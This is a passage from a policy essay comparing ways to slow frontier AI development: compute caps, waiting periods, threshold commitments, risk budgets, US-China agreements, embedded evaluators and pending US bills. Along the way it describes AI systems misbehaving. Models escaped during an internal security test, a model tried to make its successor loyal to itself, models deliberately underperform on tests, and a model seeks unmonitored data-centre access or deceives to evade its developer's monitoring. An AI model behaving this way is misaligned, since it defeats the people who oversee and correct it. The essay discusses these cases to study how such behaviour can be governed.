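Publication removes the company's private advantage, but if a safety project finds a better way to train models, every developer can then use it, including Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project also sees this drawback, and would not ask American companies to publish all their AI research except as part of an international deal. If a company instead leaves its best methods out of safety experiments to keep them secret, it studies a system unlike the one it sells.

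Because the starting share is a cautious 5%, the rule would also provide only a fifth of the safety compute that the group eventually wants for some time. As an alternative to publication, the group suggests that auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using its findings in frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum accordingly. This would let companies keep more secrets, but the rule would rely on the judgments that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

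Committing early is also riskier for a society that can't separate safety research from capabilities research. In Gan's simulations, fixing the share of compute for safety research before anyone knows how well that research works does little harm, unless the research also advances capabilities.

Poor measurement weakens a brake but does not necessarily disable it. Larsen and Dean expect an error of 6% of a company's total compute even with strong auditing. If a company under a 15% cap hid that much, it would be using 21% for capability research, two-fifths more than the rule allowed. That would be serious cheating, but it is about a third of the 64% their example company uses with no limit.

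### Pressure to loosen the limit

Every month under a brake, a developer can see the experiments it did not run and the customers waiting for a better model. If no disaster happens, supporters can credit the brake and opponents can say it was never needed. Neither side can prove its case, but opponents can point to what the developer gave up. The AI Futures Project itself expects domestic rules of this kind to last only a fairly limited time.

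A brake can also weaken gradually. When a company with a threshold commitment ignores an alarm, critics can point to the date and the promise it broke. By contrast, raising a research cap from 15% to 17% looks routine, and so does the next increase. An agency that can lengthen a waiting period as the danger grows may also be able to shorten it when companies complain.

The reply is that a numerical limit is easier to defend than a judgment about safety. A compute limit can apply equally to all frontier companies, and the AI Futures Project argues that bribery would be easier to catch because a company has either exceeded the limit or it hasn't. Regulators who have to decide whether each model is safe face the same commercial pressure, with less to support their decisions. Westover expects arguments about the safety of dangerous models to be confusing and controversial, because nobody yet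 knows how to make a compelling one, even in theory. Companies might then carry on as before, with official approval.

Fixed numbers also have a weakness, because they do not change in response to events. Suppose a company catches one of its models trying to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to people. The AI Futures Project says that slowing down would probably help, but that the company should take the model out of use until good protections are in place. The company could keep the model running without violating a cap on research compute or a waiting period that has already expired.

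A compute cap may even discourage some precautions. Developers can choose designs that are easier to understand but need more computing power for the same result, and that choice is harder to justify when research compute is scarce. For the long term, the AI Futures Project prefers a limit on the risk itself, partly because it would reward companies for using safer designs, even ones that are ten times less efficient.

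### When every test fails

The case for a brake is strongest when evaluators can't tell how dangerous a model is. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may not work as well as expected.

Compute limits and waiting periods don't depend on measuring capability. If models got full marks on every test, or deliberately did badly, an auditor could still count chip-hours and check dates. A speed limit defined by test scores would fail in both cases. Compute limits and waiting periods would still slow development, but nobody would know by how much, because the regulator would have lost the best guide to whether a compute limit was too loose or too tight.

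Even an imprecise delay gives people time to find problems that no test was designed to find. Samuel Hammond, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that human delays used to create automatic buffers between models. Researchers used these buffers to explore what a new model could do, and defenders used them to strengthen their systems. He expects automated research to remove the buffers and wants companies to coordinate to create artificial ones.

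But a buffer only provides time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that safe development needs: restraining AI, building new capabilities safely, and judging how risky they are. A brake provides the first and gives people time to work on the other two.

The models in the Hugging Face attack broke out during an internal cybersecurity test. A cap on research compute might have delayed those models, but it would not have required OpenAI to isolate them properly once they were running. Even the strict waiting period proposed on LessWrong, which would forbid every use of a new model except safety testing, could have allowed that test.

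## How does competition affect each model?

A developer that holds back has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. A threshold commitment usually binds the leader first, because the leader is the first to build a dangerous model. A common pace limit binds every developer from the same day, but it also makes catching up harder for developers behind the leader.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader has just reached a threshold of 130 and its rival is at 120. Both gain 5 points a quarter, so the rival is six months behind. Safeguards take six months to build.

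| Rule | Leader and rival after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 140 and 130 | 150 and 140 |
| Threshold commitment by the leader only | 130 and 130 | 140 and 140 |
| Threshold commitment by both | 130 and 130 | 140 and 130 |
| Common limit of 2.5 points a quarter | 135 and 125 | 140 and 130 |

If only the leader has made the commitment, it loses its lead in six months. If both have made it, the rival later stops too and the leader regains its lead, so after a year the scores are the same as under the speed limit. But the leader has to stop first and trust the rival to do the same later. The rival may also need a shorter stop, since it can copy the leader's safeguards.

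Under the common limit, both developers give something up at the same time, and each can check on the other before losing much. The rival may still object, because its 10-point gap now represents a year of progress instead of six months, and other companies that are behind might object too. Amodei counts keeping the lead as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

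A brake's design affects who gains from it. Capping the percentage of its compute that each company can spend on research favors whoever owns the most chips, while the same fixed limit for every company would remove that advantage. A waiting period that covers only models that advance the frontier, such as Anthropic's 14-day period, mainly constrains the leader, much as a threshold does.

### When it pays to stop alone

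In this example, two developers each choose whether to stop or continue. A developer that continues while the other stops takes most of the market. Each developer that continues raises the probability of a catastrophe by the same amount, and a catastrophe would reduce each developer's payoff by 100. The table shows one developer's payoff, again with invented numbers.

| Developer and rival | Gain before counting risk | Payoff if each adds 2% | Payoff if each adds 10% |
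|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Developer continues, rival stops | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Developer stops, rival continues | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| Both continue | 7 | 3 | −13 |

At 2%, a developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 9 instead of 5 if the rival stops, and 3 instead of −1 if the rival continues. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers therefore continue and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had stopped.

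At 10%, a developer does better by stopping whether its rival stops (5 rather than 1) or continues (−9 rather than −13), so neither needs a promise from the other. Continuing always brings a benefit of 6 in this example, so a developer should stop when the risk it adds lowers its expected payoff by more than 6, which happens above 6%. Between 1% and 6%, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Below 1%, both do better by continuing.

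The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the real companies are in the high-risk position. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Irving writes, "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma," and says that nobody at a frontier lab can rationally do capabilities research right now. Mowshowitz notes that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. He did not yet agree with Irving, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier, before more details of the Hugging Face attack came out.

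Irving also argues that when one lab stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. In the example, this could happen if the risk were instead 10% whether one or both developers continued. Stopping would still be better if the rival stopped (5 versus 1), but continuing would now be better if the rival continued (−3 versus −9). Each developer would do better by matching the other, so one that visibly stopped would give the other a reason to stop too.

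The disagreement is therefore partly about how much risk a company's own work adds, which can differ greatly from the total risk. A developer that considers itself the most careful may think its presence at the frontier makes everyone safer, as in the argument that AI is more likely to go well if Anthropic builds it. It would then see no reason to stop alone, however dangerous AI became. Developers also act on their own estimates, so if one thinks its work adds 10% to the risk and another thinks its work adds 3%, only the first will stop.

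This gives threshold commitments an advantage. They require restraint when there is new evidence of danger, which is when a developer is most likely to find stopping worthwhile anyway. A brake applies while the risk may still look small, so developers will usually prefer to continue unless someone penalizes them for it. In the 2% case, a penalty of more than 4 would be enough.

### Escape clauses

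Without such a penalty, a careful developer may refuse to sign anything that could leave it behind a careless one. Escape clauses are supposed to solve this problem. Forethought would let a developer break its speed limit to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". It makes a similar exception to a second pledge, to use more than twice as much compute for running AI on alignment work as on improving capabilities. The developer could declare a dire situation and drop this pledge if a less careful rival that used a smaller share on alignment threatened to overtake it.

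Such a clause can make a commitment ineffective even if everyone is sincere. Suppose two developers have the same speed limit and the same exception. Each knows its own precautions in detail but learns about the other's mainly from announcements and news of accidents, so each may conclude that the other is less cautious. When one speeds up, the other has better evidence for its suspicion and speeds up too. Both are then going faster than the limit without having broken their policies. In a larger group, one careless company could release all the others from their limits.

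Suspicion may also grow as AI takes over more of the research. Forethought points out that companies can roughly observe how many chips a rival has, so as long as progress depends on chips, they can rule out that the rival is secretly racing ahead. But they could not see a sudden improvement in its algorithms.

A narrower escape clause would do less damage. It could require an outside body to decide whether the rival was less cautious, allow the developer to match the rival's speed but not exceed it, and lapse once the rival slowed down. Even then, the least careful company would set the pace, so an escape clause protects a developer's position better than it protects the public.

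### Agreements among companies

The companies could try to escape the dilemma through a binding agreement, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If the leading developers agreed to delay better products, a court might treat it like any other agreement to limit output. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A shared brake carries more antitrust risk than a threshold policy that one company adopts on its own, because the brake requires an agreement between competitors and its purpose is to slow them down.

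Samuel Hammond, the policy writer who wants artificial buffers between models, proposes an agreement in the style of section 708 of the Defense Production Act. That section lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. In his version, quoted by Mowshowitz, AI companies would form a consortium with narrow antitrust exemptions. It would share safety and security practices, set standards, collect incident reports, monitor internal use of models, and pay for an independent body to test them. It would also enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

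Unlike Irving, Hammond thinks the companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, mainly with one another and to a lesser extent with China. He considers the consortium the best bet in the short time available, though he is open to other approaches. But the consortium could do little about a company that never joined. A law could bind every frontier company without needing an antitrust exemption, but would probably take longer.

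The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might also reduce risk step by step if they all trusted the same outside risk assessments. They would then be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each has a reason to cooperate so that the others keep cooperating. The group calls this arrangement very fragile, since one defection could send everyone back to racing.

The 2% example shows what the arrangement depends on. Suppose the developers receive those payoffs every quarter, and the agreement collapses when one discovers that the other has secretly continued. The cheat gains 4 a quarter until then, by getting 9 instead of 5, and loses 2 a quarter afterwards, by getting 3 instead of 5. Let q be the probability that the contest lasts another quarter, and m the number of quarters before anyone notices the cheating. Keeping the agreement pays if

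qᵐ ≥ 2/3.

q must be at least 67% if detection takes one quarter, and at least 90% if it takes a year. Slow detection is therefore most damaging when developers think one company may soon win outright, as they might if AI were close to automating its own development.

### Slowing down in one country

Chinese companies might not slow down even if every American company did, but the AI Futures Project argues that an American brake would slow them too. Chinese developers make much of their progress by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and by using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less worth copying or stealing.

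In August 2026 the group put the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the lead is six months, this implies that Chinese companies would move at half their present speed without new American advances to learn from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that catching up would take around six months, which is roughly how long it would take if Chinese progress did not slow.

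A brake that halves American speed would use up the lead more slowly. If Chinese companies kept their full speed, a six-month lead would last a year. If half of their speed depends on American progress at the frontier, the brake would slow them by about a quarter, and the lead would last two years.

The main objection is that the American lead shrinks in both cases. Nobody knows how much Chinese developers depend on American work, and they might respond to a slower frontier by doing more research of their own. Some brakes would also leave them plenty to copy. For example, if a rule reserved most compute for customers, American companies would keep selling access to their existing models, and Chinese developers could distill those. The rule would deny China only the newer models that American companies had not yet built.

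The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China looked likely to overtake it. But American officials would have to notice in time, and they would know less about Chinese companies' unreleased models than about American ones. The group also thinks that slowing down while improving security might widen the American lead, because China could otherwise steal superhuman models almost as soon as American companies built them.

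China might also decide to regulate its own companies for safety reasons. If it doesn't, the group thinks domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so of extra time, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

### An agreement between countries

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence. Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model:

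- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², there are no restrictions.

The upper limit is deliberately strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the limit allows, and training gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Both models were already available when the proposal was written. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute. Because better algorithms would make smaller training runs more powerful, the agreement would also restrict some AI research.

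To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. It would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They could reach 10²² in about a week, so the rule is much better at preventing illegal training than at catching every run that needs approval.

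Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, expose some sensitive information, and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. They think a deal between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up, so the coalition would have to bring in or restrain everyone else.

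*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in mid-2026, recommends a similar bargain through a year-by-year story in which governments adopt it. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, the United States and China make a deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries make all their AI research public, which makes cheating easier to detect and gives companies less reason to race for secrets. They also convert data centers so their chips can run models but not train them.

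The scenario includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the chips that would accumulate during a long agreement. The first months of the agreement could also be expensive without preparation, since each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips until inspectors could check how they were being used.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, has since come to doubt the order of events. In an August interview with Lawfare, he said he possibly regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He thinks China is more likely to agree to rules if a good version is already in place in America, where there is public demand for regulation whatever China does. Opponents of domestic rules, by contrast, say the United States should wait for China to accept the same ones.

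### What has to be verified

Any of these arrangements requires each side to check on the other. A shared threshold requires test results that all developers can trust, and a compute limit requires trustworthy records of how chips were used.

Test results are harder to trust because they depend heavily on how the developer ran the test. An outsider has to know that the developer tested its strongest model, even if that model is only used internally, and that the testers brought out its full ability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking a finished model shortly before release would have missed the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

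Honest experts can also disagree about the same evidence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of low risk from automated AI research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the wording of its questions. If rivals had agreed to stop at a threshold for automated research, they could have had the same argument about whether Anthropic had reached it.

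Chips are easier to count, and auditors can compare a company's records with its purchases and electricity bills. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies would be enough for domestic rules. A government could tamper with its own data centers or hide chips elsewhere, so the group wants an international agreement to use physical devices as well, such as taps on the networks that connect the chips. These devices would also expose less than a treaty based on capability tests, which would probably require each country to let foreign testers examine its best models. But they wouldn't show whether a model trained within the limit was dangerous.

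### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, examine material that outsiders rarely see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a partial precedent. Companies shared their strongest internal models for the report, but METR needed their approval to disclose any non-public information.

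Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis.

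The terms are better than those METR had before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked their review, though it didn't block it or remove anything.

OpenAI followed with four assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms.

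| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Anthropic can remove non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, with six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavorable |
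| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models used only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction, under which Apollo can publish what its staff learn in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

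Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access that Transluce requests. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and its choice of evaluators but thinks the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

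The ban on publishing results about internal models matters particularly for threshold commitments. An internal research model caused most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but rival companies and the public will not.

Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a difficult case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose the removals and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

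A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of December 4 (White, 2026) because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

According to the letter, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on a different measure, whether automation has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, but the two are close enough that METR's findings matter a great deal. A competitor deciding whether to trust Anthropic's threshold would have to rely on METR's judgment.

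The same secrecy would affect a compute limit. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it cannot share publicly for commercial reasons. Evaluators with enough access could check those records privately, but competitors could compare figures only if the companies let the evaluators publish at least the totals.

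## Can the two be combined, and do current bills combine them?

A developer can be under both kinds of rule at once. In the earlier invented example, the developer with a brake of 5 points a quarter passed the threshold of 130 in the seventh quarter and had no duty to add safeguards. If it had also made a threshold commitment, the alarm would have sounded at the end of that quarter, with the score at 134. The safeguards would have been ready six months later, with the score at 144, still below 150, the point of serious harm. The developer would never have had to halt, because the brake would have given it enough time to add the safeguards.

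That combination simply puts one rule on top of the other. The designs from the 2026 debate tie them together more closely.

### A brake that follows measured capability

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the government would adjust the compute minimums as it measured what the companies' models could do. These measurements could focus on risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and would ideally include some private tests, which are harder for companies to game.

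The group gives no formula. A simple version would adjust the share of compute that a company may use for capability research according to the target speed s and the speed v that the regulator measured:

new share = old share × s/v.

If the target is 7 points a year and a company with a 30% share improved by 14, its share falls to 15%. Halving research compute probably won't halve progress exactly, so the regulator would have to measure and adjust again. Each round takes time, so the adjustments could come too late if progress suddenly accelerated.

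The limit could instead depend on the level of capability. A late alarm would then do less damage, because some limit would already be in force. Suppose developers may improve at 14 points a year up to the threshold T and at 7 points a year beyond it, so a 7-point safety margin lasts a year. If tests underestimate capability by 3.5 points, the tighter limit starts halfway through the margin, which still lasts nine months. With no brake, a developer might improve at 28 points a year. The margin would then last three months, and the same error would use up half of it before anyone responded.

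But tying the brake to tests brings back some of their weaknesses. If the compute cap depends on test scores, a company can keep its limit loose by making its models look weak, which would gain it nothing under a fixed cap. Worse, when models outgrow the tests, scores stop rising, measured speed falls towards zero, and the formula above loosens the brake just when the regulator knows least. A safer rule would tighten the brake automatically but loosen it only after someone had checked that the tests still worked.

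One bill in Congress would require measurement but not a brake. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can develop later models on their own. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds directly to the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*.

### OpenAI's ladder of limits

On November 30, 2026, the day that Amodei disclosed Anthropic's delays, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles:

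- The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
- Before going past each capability threshold, a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

This is a series of threshold commitments that put the burden of proof on the developer, which must stay below each limit until it has made its case. Critics of conditional pauses asked for something similar in 2023, though they wanted someone outside the company to judge the case.

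A ladder like this can also act as a brake. Let g be the distance between one limit and the next, v the speed at which a developer improves between them, and p the time it needs at each limit to build safeguards and show that they work. Its average speed is

g / (g/v + p),

which always stays below g/p, however fast AI development becomes. The table uses limits 7 points apart and a six-month wait at each.

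| Speed between limits (points a year) | Time to reach the next limit | Average speed, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 months | 7.0 points a year |
| 28 | 3 months | 9.3 points a year |
| 98 | under 1 month | 12.3 points a year |

Development between the limits becomes seven times faster, but the average speed less than doubles. The effect depends on p, however. A developer that prepares its safeguards early can pass a limit almost without stopping, which is good if the safeguards work but bad if the judge is lenient.

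OpenAI has not said who the judge would be. As Constantin points out, the post also leaves open where the first limit should be set and what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI thinks society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Who makes the judgment could matter immediately. OpenAI released Astra even though its own tests had shown that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. An outside judge deciding whether people could still monitor the model might have reached a different decision from the same results.

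### A budget for risk

Capability and compute are only stand-ins for danger. The AI Futures Project thinks the best regime in principle would limit the estimated risk itself. It would work roughly like this:

1. The government selects several outside risk assessors, who get employee-level access to every frontier company.
2. Each assessor estimates the existential risk from a company's operations over a specific future period.
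3. The government takes a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company.
4. A company must keep its average below a set limit, for example 1% a month.

The estimates have to be made in advance because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that permanently ends human control. A risk budget applies at all times, as a brake does, but how much it restrains a company depends on evidence of danger, as with an alarm. A company with strong evidence of safety could move quickly, while one without it might have to slow down, add safeguards or take a model out of use.

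The 1% figure comes from an example with three frontier companies. The assessors expect that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if nobody slows down, and think the regime could reduce it to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

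The group does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk r, and the chance of getting through all of them is 60%, then

(1 − r)⁵⁴ = 0.60, so r = 1 − 0.60^(1/54) ≈ 0.94%.

The same calculation for a 75% chance of takeover gives about 2.5% a month, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by nearly two-thirds. The group adds that the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the maximum would have to be higher than the average.

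The group calls even this limit "enormously high". US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times the aviation limit per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. Yet the group thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to reach 1%. To convince the assessors, they might need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model that is trying to get unmonitored access to a data center, and internal rules that make people follow those plans.

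Another problem with a monthly limit is that the total risk would rise if companies went slower and kept using their whole allowance each month. The 18 months in the example is the time AI would take at full speed, but the regime is partly meant to slow it down.

| Companies and duration | Monthly limit that keeps the total at 40% | Total risk at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 companies, 18 months | 0.94% | 42% |
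| 4 companies, 18 months | 0.71% | 52% |
| 3 companies, 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |

The government would therefore have to lower the limit whenever it expected the dangerous period to last longer or whenever another company reached the frontier. A budget for the whole period, shared among the companies, would avoid some of these reductions, but the companies would then argue over their shares.

### Why the best rule in principle may be hard to run

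A risk budget is attractive mainly because it rewards whatever makes a company safer, including a step as simple as giving a named person the authority to withdraw a misbehaving model. It also lets a company go ahead with a more capable model if the company can show that the model is safe, which gives researchers longer to use it for safety research and other valuable work.

All of this depends on the assessors being right. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's report on frontier companies makes no quantitative risk estimates, which the regime would require. People also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. If they wait until more than a billion people are dead, governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then. Earlier markers, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's data center, are more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on.

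Companies would also press the assessors to find their systems safe, and the group thinks it is difficult to build an institution that withstands such pressure. To give in, an assessor would only have to choose a slightly more optimistic estimate from a wide range of defensible ones. If the assessors gave in, the regime could be worse than nothing, because it might replace rules that are harder to game.

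A hostile government could exploit the same room for judgment. An official who wanted to punish one company could favor assessors who thought it dangerous, and the assessors' bias would be hard to prove. Using the same weights for every company helps only if the assessors are fair.

The budget could also miss dangers outside a company's own monthly risk. For example, a company might handle its model safely but secure it poorly, and a less careful rival might then steal it. A company trying to meet next month's limit may also neglect research that would take years to produce results. These are reasons to keep some simpler brake alongside a risk budget, at least until the assessors have a record that people can check.

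### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

A government can learn what is happening from risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, but these don't slow anything down by themselves. The speed limit is a continuous brake, starting with the waiting period described earlier.

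Amodei says the government could carry out the last principle by limiting the compute that companies use for AI research, or by blocking models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He prefers blocking models, which fits his earlier definition of pacing as taking enough time over safeguards. It would also let a company with good safeguards keep going, whereas a compute limit would slow companies regardless of their safeguards.

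In the terms used here, he wants a ladder with a waiting period. Like OpenAI's, the ladder would depend on someone's judgment of whether the safeguards are good enough. The waiting period would still apply if that judgment were wrong, but the projections discussed earlier suggest that 60 to 90 days would delay the most dangerous capabilities by only a few months. By January 15, 2027, Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on pace, which may show how strict the standard would be.

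Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had offered lawmakers a narrower draft bill. The bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block the launch of a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). These harms are much smaller than the thousands of deaths described in Anthropic's own first policy, but as reported, the bill would let the government block only a model's launch.

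Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Amodei's November principles go further than the draft, but that doesn't mean Anthropic will support bill text that goes as far.

### What the laws and bills would do

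The table compares three state laws, four federal proposals and a new California bill. Only the state laws have passed.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Restraint | Who decides | What ends the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Thresholds in the developer's own framework | Whatever the framework promises | The developer | Whatever the framework says |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | As in California | As in California | The developer | As in California |
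| Illinois SB 315 (takes effect at the start of 2027) | As in California | As in California | The developer, with outside audits from 2028 | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | A finding that a model is dangerous | The government may block the model | A new Commerce Department regulator | The regulator's decision |
| MONITOR Act (introduced December 3, 2026) | A plan to release an advanced model | No release without approval | A new Commerce Department regulator | Approval |
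| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal or external deployment. Pace limits need no trigger | Federal safety standards. The government may also limit pace | The Commerce Department, including CAISI | Meeting the standards. Pace limits last until CAISI changes them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (introduced September 2026) | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits. The pause needs no trigger | A ban on such systems and a pause on advanced development | Congress, with a new federal department | Unclear |
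| California SB 27 (introduced December 7, 2026) | None | A cap on research compute and a waiting period | The legislature, and later a state agency | The wait expires for each model. The state can move the limits |

### State laws that hold companies to their own words

The state laws mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around this approach. California's SB 53 also requires developers to follow their frameworks, so a framework's promise to halt has legal force, but the law doesn't require developers to make such a promise.

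A law like this may even give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing doesn't show that the law was the cause, but any company's lawyers would now review a promise to stop more carefully.

New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit should make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework, but it would not strengthen a weak framework.

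The state laws also have an alarm based on incidents. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both laws define these incidents to include cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. Such cases are close to the containment failures that OpenAI's thresholds left out, but the required response is a report, and the developer can keep training while writing it.

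### Bills that let the government stop a model

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares how far each one goes.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and has no binding federal safety standards. A bipartisan group introduced the first version on July 23. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation noted that it also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version.

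Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse the default by barring developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. An inconclusive test could then be enough to keep the model off the market. But the requirement applies to release, so a company could presumably still use an unapproved model to build the next one, unless the government used its separate power to block dangerous models.

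The SAFE AI Act covers internal use too. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any deployment, and the models would have to meet federal standards. The other two bills rely on independent organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company whose agents hacked another firm might have to pay for the damage, which would give it a reason to be careful even below any threshold.

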